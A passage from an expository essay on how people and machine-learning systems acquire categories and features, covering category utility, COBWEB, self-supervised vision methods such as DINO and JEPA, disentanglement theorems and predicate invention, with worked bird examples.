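Blumson proposes some logical limits on the weights. An "and" predicate should weigh at least as much as each of its parts, and an "or" predicate at most as much. The weight of an "or" predicate should also depend on more than the weights of its parts, because red and orange things resemble each other in colour while yellow and purple things do not. These limits are sensible, but both sets of weights for the nest satisfy them. Goodman thought weights reflect what matters to people, and the philosopher David Lewis thought they reflect what is natural in the world. Blumson doesn't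 choose between these views, so his solution specifies the form an answer must take but not which weights a learner should use.

### Do the world's regularities favour some predicates?

The theorem counts logical possibilities regardless of how often each occurs. If every combination of features were equally common, knowing that a bird has webbed feet would not help us predict whether it swims. In reality, webbed feet and swimming usually go together, as do feathers and wings in the example from Rosch and colleagues. A learner can observe this without labels and then prefer "has webbed feet" to "hatched first or last" because it predicts more.

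A learner that expects features to come in bundles will therefore do well in this world, though it would have no advantage when averaged over all possible worlds. The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved a similar result in 1994, showing that no learning algorithm predicts the labels of unseen examples better than random guessing when we average over every possible way of labelling examples. Evolution favours animals with the right expectations, since an animal that didn't generalise from one tiger to the next would probably not survive to have offspring.

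This is the most convincing of the replies because it gives the data a role in ranking predicates. But it assumes that the learner expects past regularities to continue, which no amount of past data can guarantee. It also assumes that the learner already measures the features that show those regularities. Someone who recorded only the hatching order and weight of each bird could not learn from those records that webbed feet go with swimming.

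The theorem is thus an argument that learners need an inductive bias, but not that a teacher must supply it. The bias could come from sense organs, the design of a network, or a goal such as prediction. Other researchers have proved a similar limit for networks trained to separate the independent factors behind unlabelled images. Supervised learning has the same problem, since labels for ten birds don't determine the label of an eleventh.

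### Category utility

If useful categories are those that help with prediction, we need a way to measure how much they help. The psychologists Gluck and Corter proposed such a measure, category utility, in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (1985). It is based on a game in which a player guesses the attributes of an unseen object. A category's utility is the number of extra attributes the player can expect to guess correctly after hearing whether the object belongs to the category.

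The player guesses each value as often as it occurs. Suppose 40% of the faces in some category have green eyes, 50% have brown eyes and 10% have blue eyes. The player says "green" 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, and likewise for the other colours. The chance of a correct guess is 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.42.

For a whole set of K categories, Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, gives the formula as

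CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [ Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)² ].

Here P(Cₖ) is the proportion of objects in category k, and Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ means that attribute i has its j-th value. The first double sum is the expected number of correct guesses when the player knows the object is in category k, and the second is the number when the player doesn't know the category. Dividing by K prevents the formula from always favouring a separate category for every object.

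Gluck and Corter tested their measure, category utility, on experiments about the basic level, the level of generality that people prefer. Hoffmann and Ziessler had taught people three artificial hierarchies of drawings, then timed how fast they could confirm that a drawing belonged to a named category. People were fastest at the top level in one hierarchy, the middle level in another and the bottom level in the third. Category utility, calculated for each category's division of the drawings into members and non-members, predicted the order of the reaction times in all three. Cue validity, which Rosch and colleagues had used to explain the basic level, was highest at the top level every time. A broader category never has lower cue validity than a narrower one within it. For example, anything with feathers is certain to be an animal but may not be a duck.

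Category utility depends on the population the objects come from, so the best grouping for a farmyard may differ from the best grouping for a zoo. Corter and Gluck (1992) later described the best categories as those that help people both make predictions and communicate with each other. They suggested that children learn certain categories early because those categories are good, rather than the reverse.

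### A worked example with four birds

Suppose we have two ducks and two hens. One duck and one hen are brown, and the others are white. We describe each bird by whether it has webbed feet, whether it swims, and its colour. Each attribute has two equally common values, so without categories a player guesses each one correctly half the time and averages 1.5 correct guesses per bird.

If the player knows whether the bird is a duck or a hen, the guesses about feet and swimming are always right, and the guess about colour is right half the time. The expected number of correct guesses is 2.5, a gain of 1, and dividing by the two categories gives a utility of 0.5. If the player knows only the bird's colour, the expected number is 2, and the utility is 0.25. Grouping by kind is therefore better, and we can work this out without labels.

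Suppose someone records colour three times, for the wing, the tail and the back. Knowing a bird's colour then gives three certain guesses instead of one, so grouping by colour gives the best predictions.

| Grouping | Utility with colour listed once | Utility with colour listed three times |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks and hens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brown birds and white birds | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each bird by itself | 0.375 | 0.625 |
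| All four together | 0 | 0 |

The birds are the same in both columns, so the best grouping depends on the list of attributes as well as on the birds. Listing colour three times has the same effect as giving it three times the weight. Whoever writes the list therefore sets the weights used in category utility.

If the program counted the three colours as one attribute because they always agree, it would also have to merge webbed feet and swimming, which always agree in these data too. Grouping by kind and grouping by colour would then tie, with a utility of 0.25 each. To merge only the colours, the program would need some basis for treating the agreement between feet and swimming as informative and the agreement among the colours as mere repetition. Data on more birds might provide one. Coots, for instance, swim without webbed feet, but a magpie would equally separate the colour of the back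 from that of the wing.

### COBWEB, a program that builds its own categories

Fisher's program COBWEB uses category utility to build a tree of categories, with the broadest at the top. Each category stores a count of its members and of their attribute values. When a new object arrives, the program works down from the top, and at each level it considers four options:

- put the object into the existing category that suits it best;
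- create a new category for it;
- merge the two categories that suit it best;
- split the best category into its subcategories.

COBWEB chooses the option with the highest category utility and continues down the tree. Merging and splitting make it less sensitive to the order of the examples. If the first twenty birds are all ducks, the program may divide them into narrow categories, which it can merge when hens arrive. It never examines all possible trees, so it can still settle on a poor one.

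In one demonstration, Fisher gave COBWEB the voting records of US senators on 14 key votes from 1985, without their party affiliations. The program divided the senators into two groups that corresponded roughly to liberals and conservatives. Within the conservative group, it put eight of the ten Democrats into a category of their own, seven of them from southern states. None of these groups had a vote that all its members shared. In this respect, they resemble the human categories that Rosch and Mervis studied.

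Fisher's other main example was a set of 47 case histories of diseased soybean plants, each with 35 attributes. Each plant had one of four diseases, which the descriptions did not mention. After three passes through the cases, COBWEB had a separate category for each disease. Fisher then added the diagnosis as a 36th attribute, treated like the others, and had the program predict it for unseen cases. The program was right 88% of the time after five cases and 100% of the time after ten. Always guessing the most common disease would have been right in only 36% of cases.

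The gains were much smaller for most other attributes. COBWEB predicted an average of 87% of values correctly across all 36 attributes after seeing half the cases, compared with 74% for always guessing the most common value. Its advantage was largest for attributes that depended strongly on the others, and it did worse than the simple guess for four nearly independent attributes. We would expect this if the program works by exploiting regularities.

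COBWEB shows that a program can find expert categories without labels, given a suitable list of attributes, but people had prepared the lists it used. The magazine *Congressional Quarterly* selected the 14 votes, and whoever described the soybeans presumably knew which symptoms mattered in plant disease. If the records had contained 35 measurements of leaf colour and one of the roots, the program might well have grouped the plants by leaf colour.

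MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, compared a new version of COBWEB with people. The program looks for the tree whose categories have the most mutual information with the attributes, so that knowing an item's category removes as much uncertainty as possible about its attributes. In one classic experiment, people learned to sort cards describing fictional club members. They did best on the most typical member of each club, even though that card had not appeared in training, and the program did the same. In another experiment, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence ratings, compared with 0.91 for an earlier model by the psychologist John Anderson.

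MacLellan and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which people sorted nonsense words, most of which resembled a prototype. People got the exceptions wrong at first and learned them about halfway through. The program showed the same delay when its one smoothing parameter was 2, but it got the exceptions right from the start when the parameter was below 0.6. The researchers chose settings that showed the effect, so this match is weaker evidence than the other two. In all these experiments, both the people and the program received category labels and a handful of ready-made features. The results therefore support prediction as an account of how people use features, but they don't show where the features come from.

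### How do people get their features?

Medin and colleagues describe several experiments in which the features people used changed with context or knowledge, rather than coming from a fixed list. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when asked to think of them as pets. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old says that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult says that both hold water and give it back later. Infants of 10 to 12 months at first generalised from one cup to others by overall similarity. Once they had experience of how the bottom of a cup keeps its contents in, they generalised by whether an object had a bottom.

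In these cases people may have been choosing among features they already had. In *The Development of Features in Object Concepts* (1998), Philippe Schyns and colleagues argued that people also create new features when they need them to tell categories apart. Schyns and Rodet supported this with an experiment in *Categorization Creates Functional Features* (1997), in which they showed people pictures of imaginary "Martian cells". Cells in one category contained a blob x, cells in another contained a blob y, and cells in a third contained x and y joined together. One group of people learned the x and y categories first, and another learned the joined category first.

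The researchers then tested both groups on cells in which x and y were both present but apart. People who had learned x and y first tended to put these cells in the joined category, as if they saw that category as "x and y". People who had learned the joined category first tended not to, as if they saw the joined shape as a single feature. Both groups had seen the same kinds of cells, so the order in which they learned the categories affected which features they used. This fits Vapnik's view that a teacher can supply predicates, although here the teacher supplied only categories and people worked out the features.

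Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths found that people can also do this without category labels. In *A Rational Model of the Effects of Distributional Information on Feature Learning* (2011), they showed people images with several parts. The parts varied independently for some people, while for others certain parts always appeared together. The first group accepted new combinations of the parts as belonging with the images they had seen, but the second group was much less willing to accept them. People apparently treated parts that varied independently as separate features and parts that always appeared together as one feature.

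Their Bayesian model likewise infers a set of features, and a table of which objects have them, that together explain the images well without using more features than necessary. It uses a rule called the Indian buffet process, so the number of features doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The rule treats objects as customers in a restaurant and features as dishes in a seemingly endless row. The n-th customer takes a dish with probability m/n if m earlier customers have taken it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, on average α/n. Popular features therefore spread, while new ones become rarer but remain possible. The parameter α controls how readily the model adds features.

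This partly replaces the hand-made list, because the model starts with the pixels of an image instead of named attributes. It would probably treat the colours of the wing, tail and back as one feature if they always matched. But it could also merge any other features that always occurred together, such as webbed feet and swimming in the four-bird example. The model also has biases, such as a preference for few features and an assumption that images are made by adding parts together. These biases suit the images in the experiments, which the researchers had made by combining parts.

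### Compression as a measure of good categories

Another proposal is that good categories describe the data briefly without losing much detail. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used this idea to compare human categories with those in language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They scored a grouping C of a set of items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × D.

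The first term, I(X; C), is the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is. It is zero if all the items are in one category, and highest if each item has its own. D measures lost detail as the average squared distance between an item's representation and the average representation of its category. A lower L is better, and β sets how much lost detail matters compared with brevity.

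In the four-bird example, if we write each attribute as 0 or 1, grouping by kind and grouping by colour both take 1 bit, but D is 0.25 for kind and 0.5 for colour. Grouping by kind therefore has the lower L. If we list colour three times, D rises to 0.75 for kind and stays at 0.5 for colour, so the order reverses, as it did with category utility. The two measures agree because, with yes-or-no attributes, the gain in correct guesses is always exactly twice the reduction in D.

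Compression also requires someone to choose β. With colour listed once and β = 1, the value used by Shani and colleagues, putting all four birds in one category gives the lowest L. Separating them into ducks and hens is best only when β is between 2 and 4. Above 4, keeping every bird separate is best.

Shani and colleagues collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, along with people's ratings of how typical each item was. For each of more than 40 language models, they used k-means to sort its representations of these words into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60. For the input layers, the paper gives an average of about 0.45, but its appendix lists much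 lower scores for the separate data sets, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT and mostly below 0.1 for the Llama models.

The models did worse on typicality. If a model's representations reflected typicality, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The tests needed access to the models' internal representations, so they did not cover the leading closed models.

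Shani and colleagues claim that language models compress more efficiently than people do, because the clusters from the models had lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. They suggest that people sacrifice efficiency for richer and more flexible concepts. But they measured D with the models' own representations, and k-means works by making D small. Clusters fitted to a model's representations will nearly always have lower L than categories that people made for other reasons, even if the people were compressing perfectly by their own measure of distance. The comparison shows only that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the models' representations.

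Shani and colleagues also found no clear relation between L and scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). With only 13 models, the result rules out a very strong relation but not a moderate one.

A fairer test of human compression would use distances as people perceive them. In *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* (2018), Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues ran such a test on colour words from more than a hundred languages, using a standard model of human colour vision to measure the distances between colours. They found that the languages' colour categories were close to the best possible trade-off between brevity and accuracy. For colour at least, people's categories do look like efficient compression when distances are measured as people perceive them.

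## How does a network learn features without labels?

People had to write COBWEB's list of attributes. A neural network can start from pixels and compute its own features, but people still design its training. They choose a self-supervised task and a loss, which is a number that falls as the network gets better at the task. A program then adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower the loss. After training, the designers usually discard the part of the network that produced the answers and keep the part that produces the representation.

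### Rebuilding a picture

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a photograph into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a photograph. The loss is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the encoder can best reduce the loss by using regularities in the photographs. "A duck facing left" is a short description of thousands of pixels, so the encoder could learn a feature for ducks.

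The reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, so if a pond fills most of a photograph, recording the colour of the water may lower the loss more than recording the shape of a bird's bill. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun measured this problem in *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024). They divided small photographs into components, ranked by how much of the variation in the pixels each explained. A classifier trained with labels was right on 45% of new photographs when it used only the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, and on 55% when it used only the bottom components, which explained 20%.

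Masked autoencoders make the task harder. Each photograph is split into square patches, about three quarters of them are hidden, and the network is trained to fill in the missing pixels. If the hidden patches include a duck's head, the network can't fill them in just by copying the colour of the nearby water. It has to infer the head from the visible tail and wing.

A common test uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) lists a linear-probe accuracy of 78.0% for a large masked autoencoder. A later paper, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), applies pixel prediction to 2 billion images from the web.

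### Telling photographs apart

Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same photograph, called views, and dissimilar representations for different photographs. Each view is a random crop, resized to a standard size, with random colour changes and sometimes a blur or a mirror flip. The network doesn't have to rebuild any part of the photograph.

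For one view, the loss is

L = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ].

Here s₊ is the similarity to the matching view, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the matching view and all the others. The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose a view of a duck has a similarity of 0.9 to its matching view, 0.1 to a view of a hen and 0 to a view of a tractor, and the temperature is 0.5. The three exponentials are then 6.05, 1.22 and 1. The matching view's share of the total is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss would be about 0.0005, so the network would learn almost nothing from these three comparisons.

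If a different duck takes the hen's place and the network gives it a similarity of 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. Contrastive learning treats every photograph as its own class, so it penalises the network for scoring two photographs of the same kind of bird as similar. Categories can emerge anyway, probably because the features that two crops of one duck share, such as feathers and a flat bill, also appear in other ducks. The penalty for grouping ducks together is also usually small, because another duck is only one of thousands of comparisons.

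Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found signs of this conflict. For each category, they measured how consistently a network's ten best units responded when something about the object changed. When the object was partly hidden, a contrastive network scored 84.2 out of 100 and a network trained on labels scored 80.9. This makes sense because a crop also hides part of an object. But the contrastive network did worse when the viewpoint changed (85.2 against 89.5) and when one member of a category replaced another (62.5 against 66.1).

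### Matching a teacher network

Self-distillation drops the comparison with other photographs. It uses two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The best-known examples are the DINO networks from Meta. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe the latest of these, which has 6.7 billion adjustable weights. Its training repeats the following steps:

1. Cut two large crops and eight small ones from a photograph.
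2. Give all ten crops to the student, but only the large ones to the teacher.
3. Have each network spread a total probability of 1 over a large set of "prototypes", which are like classes without names.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's probabilities for another.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same answer for every photograph, a failure called collapse. DINOv3 prevents this by spreading each batch of photographs evenly over the prototypes and by pushing the photographs' representations apart. It has about 256,000 prototypes and trains on well over a billion photographs, so thousands of photographs have to share each prototype. Training also encourages the networks to match a crop of a duck's bill and a crop of the whole duck to the same prototypes. Both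 requirements favour groups of photographs with similar contents, though people may not have a name for every group.

DINOv3 also hides some patches of a photograph from the student and trains it to match the teacher's representations of those patches. During long training runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that the network kept getting better at classifying whole photographs, but its representations of patches got worse after about 200,000 steps. Such a network could improve at recognizing a duck and still get worse at marking out the duck's parts. They repaired the patch representations with an extra loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

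Classification accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the features of DINOv2, the previous version, by training a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each of the network's representations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 32,000.

### Predicting a representation

LeCun's proposal for making predictions at an abstract level is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts the representation of a hidden region instead of its pixels. *DT-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss as

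L = ‖ g(f(x_C), ξ_T) − f′(x_T) ‖².

The encoder f turns the visible part of the picture, x_C, into a representation. The predictor g takes this representation and information about the target, ξ_T, such as the hidden region's position. It predicts the representation that another encoder, f′, produces for the hidden region, x_T. As in self-distillation, the weights of f′ move slowly toward those of f.

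Suppose the hidden region contains a duck's head and some ripples. Nobody could predict the exact position of each ripple, but every error adds to the loss of a network that predicts pixels. A JEPA can leave the ripples out of the representation and keep the head, which it can predict from the body. But it could also leave out everything, because its loss is zero if both encoders always produce the same list of numbers. The slow-moving encoder helps prevent this in practice. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), newer versions such as LeJEPA instead control how the representations spread out.

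Moutakanni and colleagues compared an image JEPA, which learns by predicting representations, with a masked autoencoder of the same size trained on the same photographs. The JEPA was slightly better at classifying images, with a linear-probe accuracy of 79.3% on ImageNet against the autoencoder's 78.0%. The autoencoder was better at two spatial tasks, estimating depth and outlining objects.

Video gives the method more to predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of unlabelled robot data. It could then plan movements for a robot arm that wasn't used to collect any of the data. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that predicted pixels. The features were good enough for simple physical tasks, but this doesn't show whether they correspond to human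 concepts.

### What do crops and colour changes teach?

A designer can teach a network to ignore colour by changing the colours in two views of the same image and training the network to match them. This doesn't require labels because the designer already knows that a duck in dim light is still a duck. As with Vapnik's hand-chosen invariances, a person decides before the learning starts which differences the network should ignore.

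Early contrastive methods depended heavily on these choices. Moutakanni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SimCLR and BYOL lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet when their views differed only in cropping. To find out why, they trained DINOv2 on 142 million photographs with four kinds of views. In one version, all the crops of a photograph received the same colour changes, so the network still got extra variety but was no longer learning to ignore colour.

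| Differences between views of one photograph | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on species (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Position, size and colour | 84.4% | 73.6% |
| Position and size, with shared colour changes | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Position and size, with no colour changes | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Position only, with no colour changes | 83.4% | 71.4% |

Teaching the network to ignore colour improved its score by only 0.4 points on ImageNet and not at all on species. Colour changes seem to help mostly by adding variety, which matters less when there are more photographs. A large enough collection can therefore almost replace the designers' knowledge about colour. Colour changes remain common, though. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet still includes them, along with conversion to grey and blurring.

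Crops are harder to do without. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) removed parts of the DINO recipe one at a time and trained each version on ImageNet. They tested whether each version had learned categories by giving each photograph the label of its nearest neighbours. They also checked whether it had learned parts, by seeing if a point on one object, such as the tip of a bird's bill, was most similar to the corresponding point on another object of the same kind.

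| Training | Correct categories | Correct matching points |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 recipe | 80.4% | 42.5% |
| Without predicting hidden patches | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| Two large crops only | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 47.0% | 10.6% |
| Colour changes to a single crop | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| Crops from different photographs of one category | 31.0% | 7.3% |
| Predicting hidden patches only | 1.8% | 6.8% |

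Training on two large crops from different positions gave the network most of its ability to match parts. Category accuracy was 50 points lower when the views differed only in colour than with two large crops. Adding the small crops helped much more with categories than with parts, which is further evidence that one ability can improve without a similar gain in the other.

Crops from different photographs of one category did surprisingly badly, even though choosing them required labels. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that knowing two photographs share a category can't replace matching crops of a single photograph. But ordinary supervised learning also treats different ducks as equivalent, and the supervised network in Purushwalkam and Gupta's comparison classified 76.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The poor result may therefore come from how this training method handles such pairs.

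Cropping uses less specialised knowledge than a rule about colour. It relies only on the assumption that nearby parts of a scene have something in common, and an animal gets a similar series of partial views when it moves its eyes. But this assumption doesn't make the network separate the duck from its surroundings. If both crops contain water, the network can match them by the water.

### Who chose the photographs?

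Crops work best when most of the photograph shows one thing. ImageNet photographs usually do, because people collected them as examples of named categories. Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, report an average of 1.7 objects per photograph in ImageNet and 7.3 in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Two crops of an ImageNet photograph of a duck will probably both show part of the duck, but if one crop of a farmyard scene shows a duck and the other shows a tractor, training still makes their representations more alike.

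Purushwalkam and Gupta tested whether this matters by training one network on 118,000 COCO scenes and another on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO. On single objects, the network trained on single objects had an average precision of 75.3 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for the one trained on scenes. On whole scenes, the network trained on scenes did better, with 64.4 compared with 59.6. A network can use the surroundings in a whole scene as a clue, so it can score high there without telling the objects apart.

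People had drawn the boxes around the objects in that experiment. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) compares such boxes with regions selected by a program. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny animal and vehicle pictures, linear-probe accuracy rose from 66.8% to 76.7% with the program's regions and to 78.0% with people's boxes. On a set of bird species, it rose only from 15.4% to 16.3% with the program's regions and to 18.2% with people's boxes. A network trained on a similar number of ImageNet photographs reached 23.8% on the birds. The program's regions therefore gave much of the benefit of people's boxes on CIFAR-10, but they couldn't make up for a lack of bird photographs in training.

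Van Gansbeke and colleagues dispute that scenes are a handicap. They found that crops of the same photograph nearly always overlapped, and that reducing the overlap did little harm. After fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network using labels for a new task, networks trained on COCO did as well as networks trained on ImageNet. But fine-tuning can create new features, so linear probes are better evidence of what a network learned without labels. In those tests, networks trained on ImageNet were better at recognizing pet breeds (68.9% against 62.6%), while networks trained on COCO were better at recognizing kinds of places (47.3% against 45.0%). The choice of photographs therefore affects which distinctions are easy to read from the representation.

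Recent systems select photographs on a much larger scale. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public images from Instagram. They used an earlier DINO network to group the images by similarity, then sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.7 billion. They also retrieved images that resembled existing research collections, and used batches of pure ImageNet for a tenth of the training. After a shortened training run, a network trained on this mixture had a linear-probe accuracy of 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on unselected images. The difference was much larger on species from iNaturalist, where the accuracies were 87.0% and 70.1%.

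The network learned most of the ImageNet categories from unselected photographs, but selection helped a lot with finer distinctions, such as those between similar birds. Even the "unselected" images had been taken and shared by people, who post pictures of things that interest them and tend to point the camera at those things.

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* criticises the DINO networks for using test collections to choose their training images, because this biases the networks towards those tests. Its own method samples images more often when they are hard to reconstruct, and removes images with little variety in colour, which are often pages of text. But *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) still describes choosing images for their similarity to those in existing collections. It reduces 2 billion web images to 161 million, about five sixths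 of which a program retrieved this way.

Video reduces the photographer's role somewhat. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), filtering a large set of YouTube videos improved the smaller network's accuracy only modestly, from 70.9% to 73.1% on a test of hand movements and from 80.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet. In *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a single 65-minute video of a walk through Zurich. Their network was 8 percentage points better at locating objects than earlier self-supervised methods. However, it also learned from depth estimates made by another network, which had been trained on other data. Other researchers have used recordings from cameras worn by infants, who don't compose shots for an audience.

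### Can a network recover the separate causes of a picture?

A duck's appearance in a photograph depends on its size, its pose, the light and other causes. Researchers call these causes factors of variation, and call a representation disentangled if each feature changes with only one factor. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can guarantee finding such a representation from unlabelled data alone, even if the factors are independent.

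To see why, suppose a program draws ducks from two independent numbers, size a and brightness b. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two new numbers:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and we can recover a and b from them. A network whose features are u and v can therefore rebuild every picture as well as one whose features are a and b. But u is high for large, bright ducks, and v is high for large, dark ones. We can't tell from any number of pictures which pair the drawing program used. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors with a smooth distribution, there are infinitely many equally good alternatives in which every feature mixes all the factors. Like the ugly duckling theorem, it shows that some preference has to come from outside the data.

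Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of pictures with known factors, using six autoencoder methods with various penalties that encourage independent features. Settings and random starting weights often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no clear evidence that disentangled features reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks, which is the benefit Vapnik expects from good predicates.

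The problem is easier when the learner can compare related pictures. Suppose the light on a duck gets brighter, so that b rises by 1 and a stays the same. In the other description, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71. A learner designed to favor descriptions in which few factors change at once will choose a and b. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs of pictures are enough to recover the factors if some factors stay the same within each pair and the learner is told how many changed, even if it isn't told which ones. Their practical method also estimates this number, and it reliably recovered the factors on several artificial data sets.

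David Klindt and colleagues proved a similar result for change over time in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2021). They assumed that factors mostly change a little and occasionally change a lot. If the learner adds up the absolute changes in the example, which suits this assumption, it gets 1 for a and b but 1.41 for u and v. If it adds up the squared changes, which would suit changes that follow a bell curve, it gets 1 for both pairs and can't choose between them.

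Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, contrastive learning on altered views of an image, such as crops and colour changes, separates what the views share, which they call content, from what differs between them, which they call style. But the theorem only guarantees recovery of the content as a block, without one feature for a duck's bill and another for its feet. If water appears in every view, it counts as content along with the duck.

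Natural data fit some of these assumptions better than others. The assumption about time has some direct support, because Klindt and colleagues measured the positions and sizes of objects in natural videos and found many small changes with occasional large ones. A duck also plausibly keeps its shape while it moves or the light changes. Independence is much less plausible, since webbed feet go with swimming, and birds that swim tend to appear near water. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2021), Frederik Träuble and colleagues studied the effect of such correlations in 4,260 models and found that correlated factors became mixed in the learned features. They could separate the factors by using pairs of related pictures or a few labels. Most of the proofs also assume that the picture determines every factor, but a picture of a duck with its feet under water doesn't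 show whether they are webbed.

Video supports assumptions that unrelated photographs don't, which favours it as a source of predicates. But the reliable successes so far have mostly been on simple pictures with a few factors.

### From features to relations

Even perfectly disentangled features would leave out which object plays which role in a relation. If one photograph shows a duck following a hen and another shows a hen following a duck, a list with one number each for "duck", "hen" and "following" is the same for both. A network can encode the difference in some other combination of numbers, but the list has no built-in way to express who follows whom. Logic expresses this order with predicates that apply to more than one object, so follows(duck, hen) and follows(hen, duck) are different statements.

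Programs that learn logical rules can also invent predicates. Mota, Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Predicate Invention using Shared NeMuS*, give an example with family relations. A program knows that Jake is Alice's father and Matilda is her mother, and it has to learn what "ancestor" means from examples. Suppose Alice is Bob's mother. From the example that Jake is Bob's ancestor, the program might conclude that an ancestor is the father of someone's mother, which would exclude Matilda. Instead, it can invent a predicate that covers both kinds of fact:

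new(X, Y) if father(X, Y) or mother(X, Y).

It can then define X as an ancestor of Y if new(X, Y) is true, or if new(X, Z) is true and Z is an ancestor of Y. People would call the invented predicate "parent". The predicate also shortens other rules. Defining "great-grandparent" in terms of fathers and mothers takes eight rules, one for each possible sequence, but defining it in terms of parents takes only one.

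The program learns "parent" with help from the user, who specifies that "father" and "mother" may be two cases of something more general and supplies the examples of ancestors. Mota and colleagues also start with facts already written in logic, so their program doesn't have to find people or relations in a picture.

More recent systems begin with images or robot experience. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), Ashay Athalye and colleagues gave a robot a few demonstrations as sequences of images. A vision-language model (a network trained on pictures and text) proposed many predicates and classified each as true or false from the camera images. A second program kept a small set that let the robot predict the effects of its actions and plan. The robot could then pursue new goals with new arrangements of objects. *VisualPredicator* (2025), by Yichao Liang and colleagues, similarly creates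 predicates as short programs that can query a vision-language model, and revises them as a simulated robot gains experience.

In both systems, the candidate predicates come from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. That writing probably includes "on", "inside" and "empty" many times, so these systems are stronger evidence that a machine can select useful predicates than that it can discover them without people.

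*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), by Bowen Li and colleagues, describes a system called IVNTR that relies less on language. It guesses which of a robot's actions should make an unknown predicate true or false, then trains a small network to compute a predicate that changes in that way during the demonstrations. If the training fails, the guess was probably wrong, and the system tries another. Across six kinds of planning problem, the robot succeeded on 77% of new tasks on average, while most earlier methods stayed below 35%. People still supplied the demonstrations and the list of actions, but nobody had to name the predicates. Training on these changes also helps select useful predicates, because a predicate that no action changes in a regular way is of little use in a plan.

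## Do single learned features match the attributes people name?

Single neurons are the simplest features to compare with attributes people name, such as "webbed feet". Each neuron supplies one of the numbers in the network's representation. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. It might be active for webbed feet, tractors and striped shirts, so no single name fits it.

Fel and colleagues describe the usual explanation, that networks represent far more features than they have neurons. A network can do this by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few are present at once.

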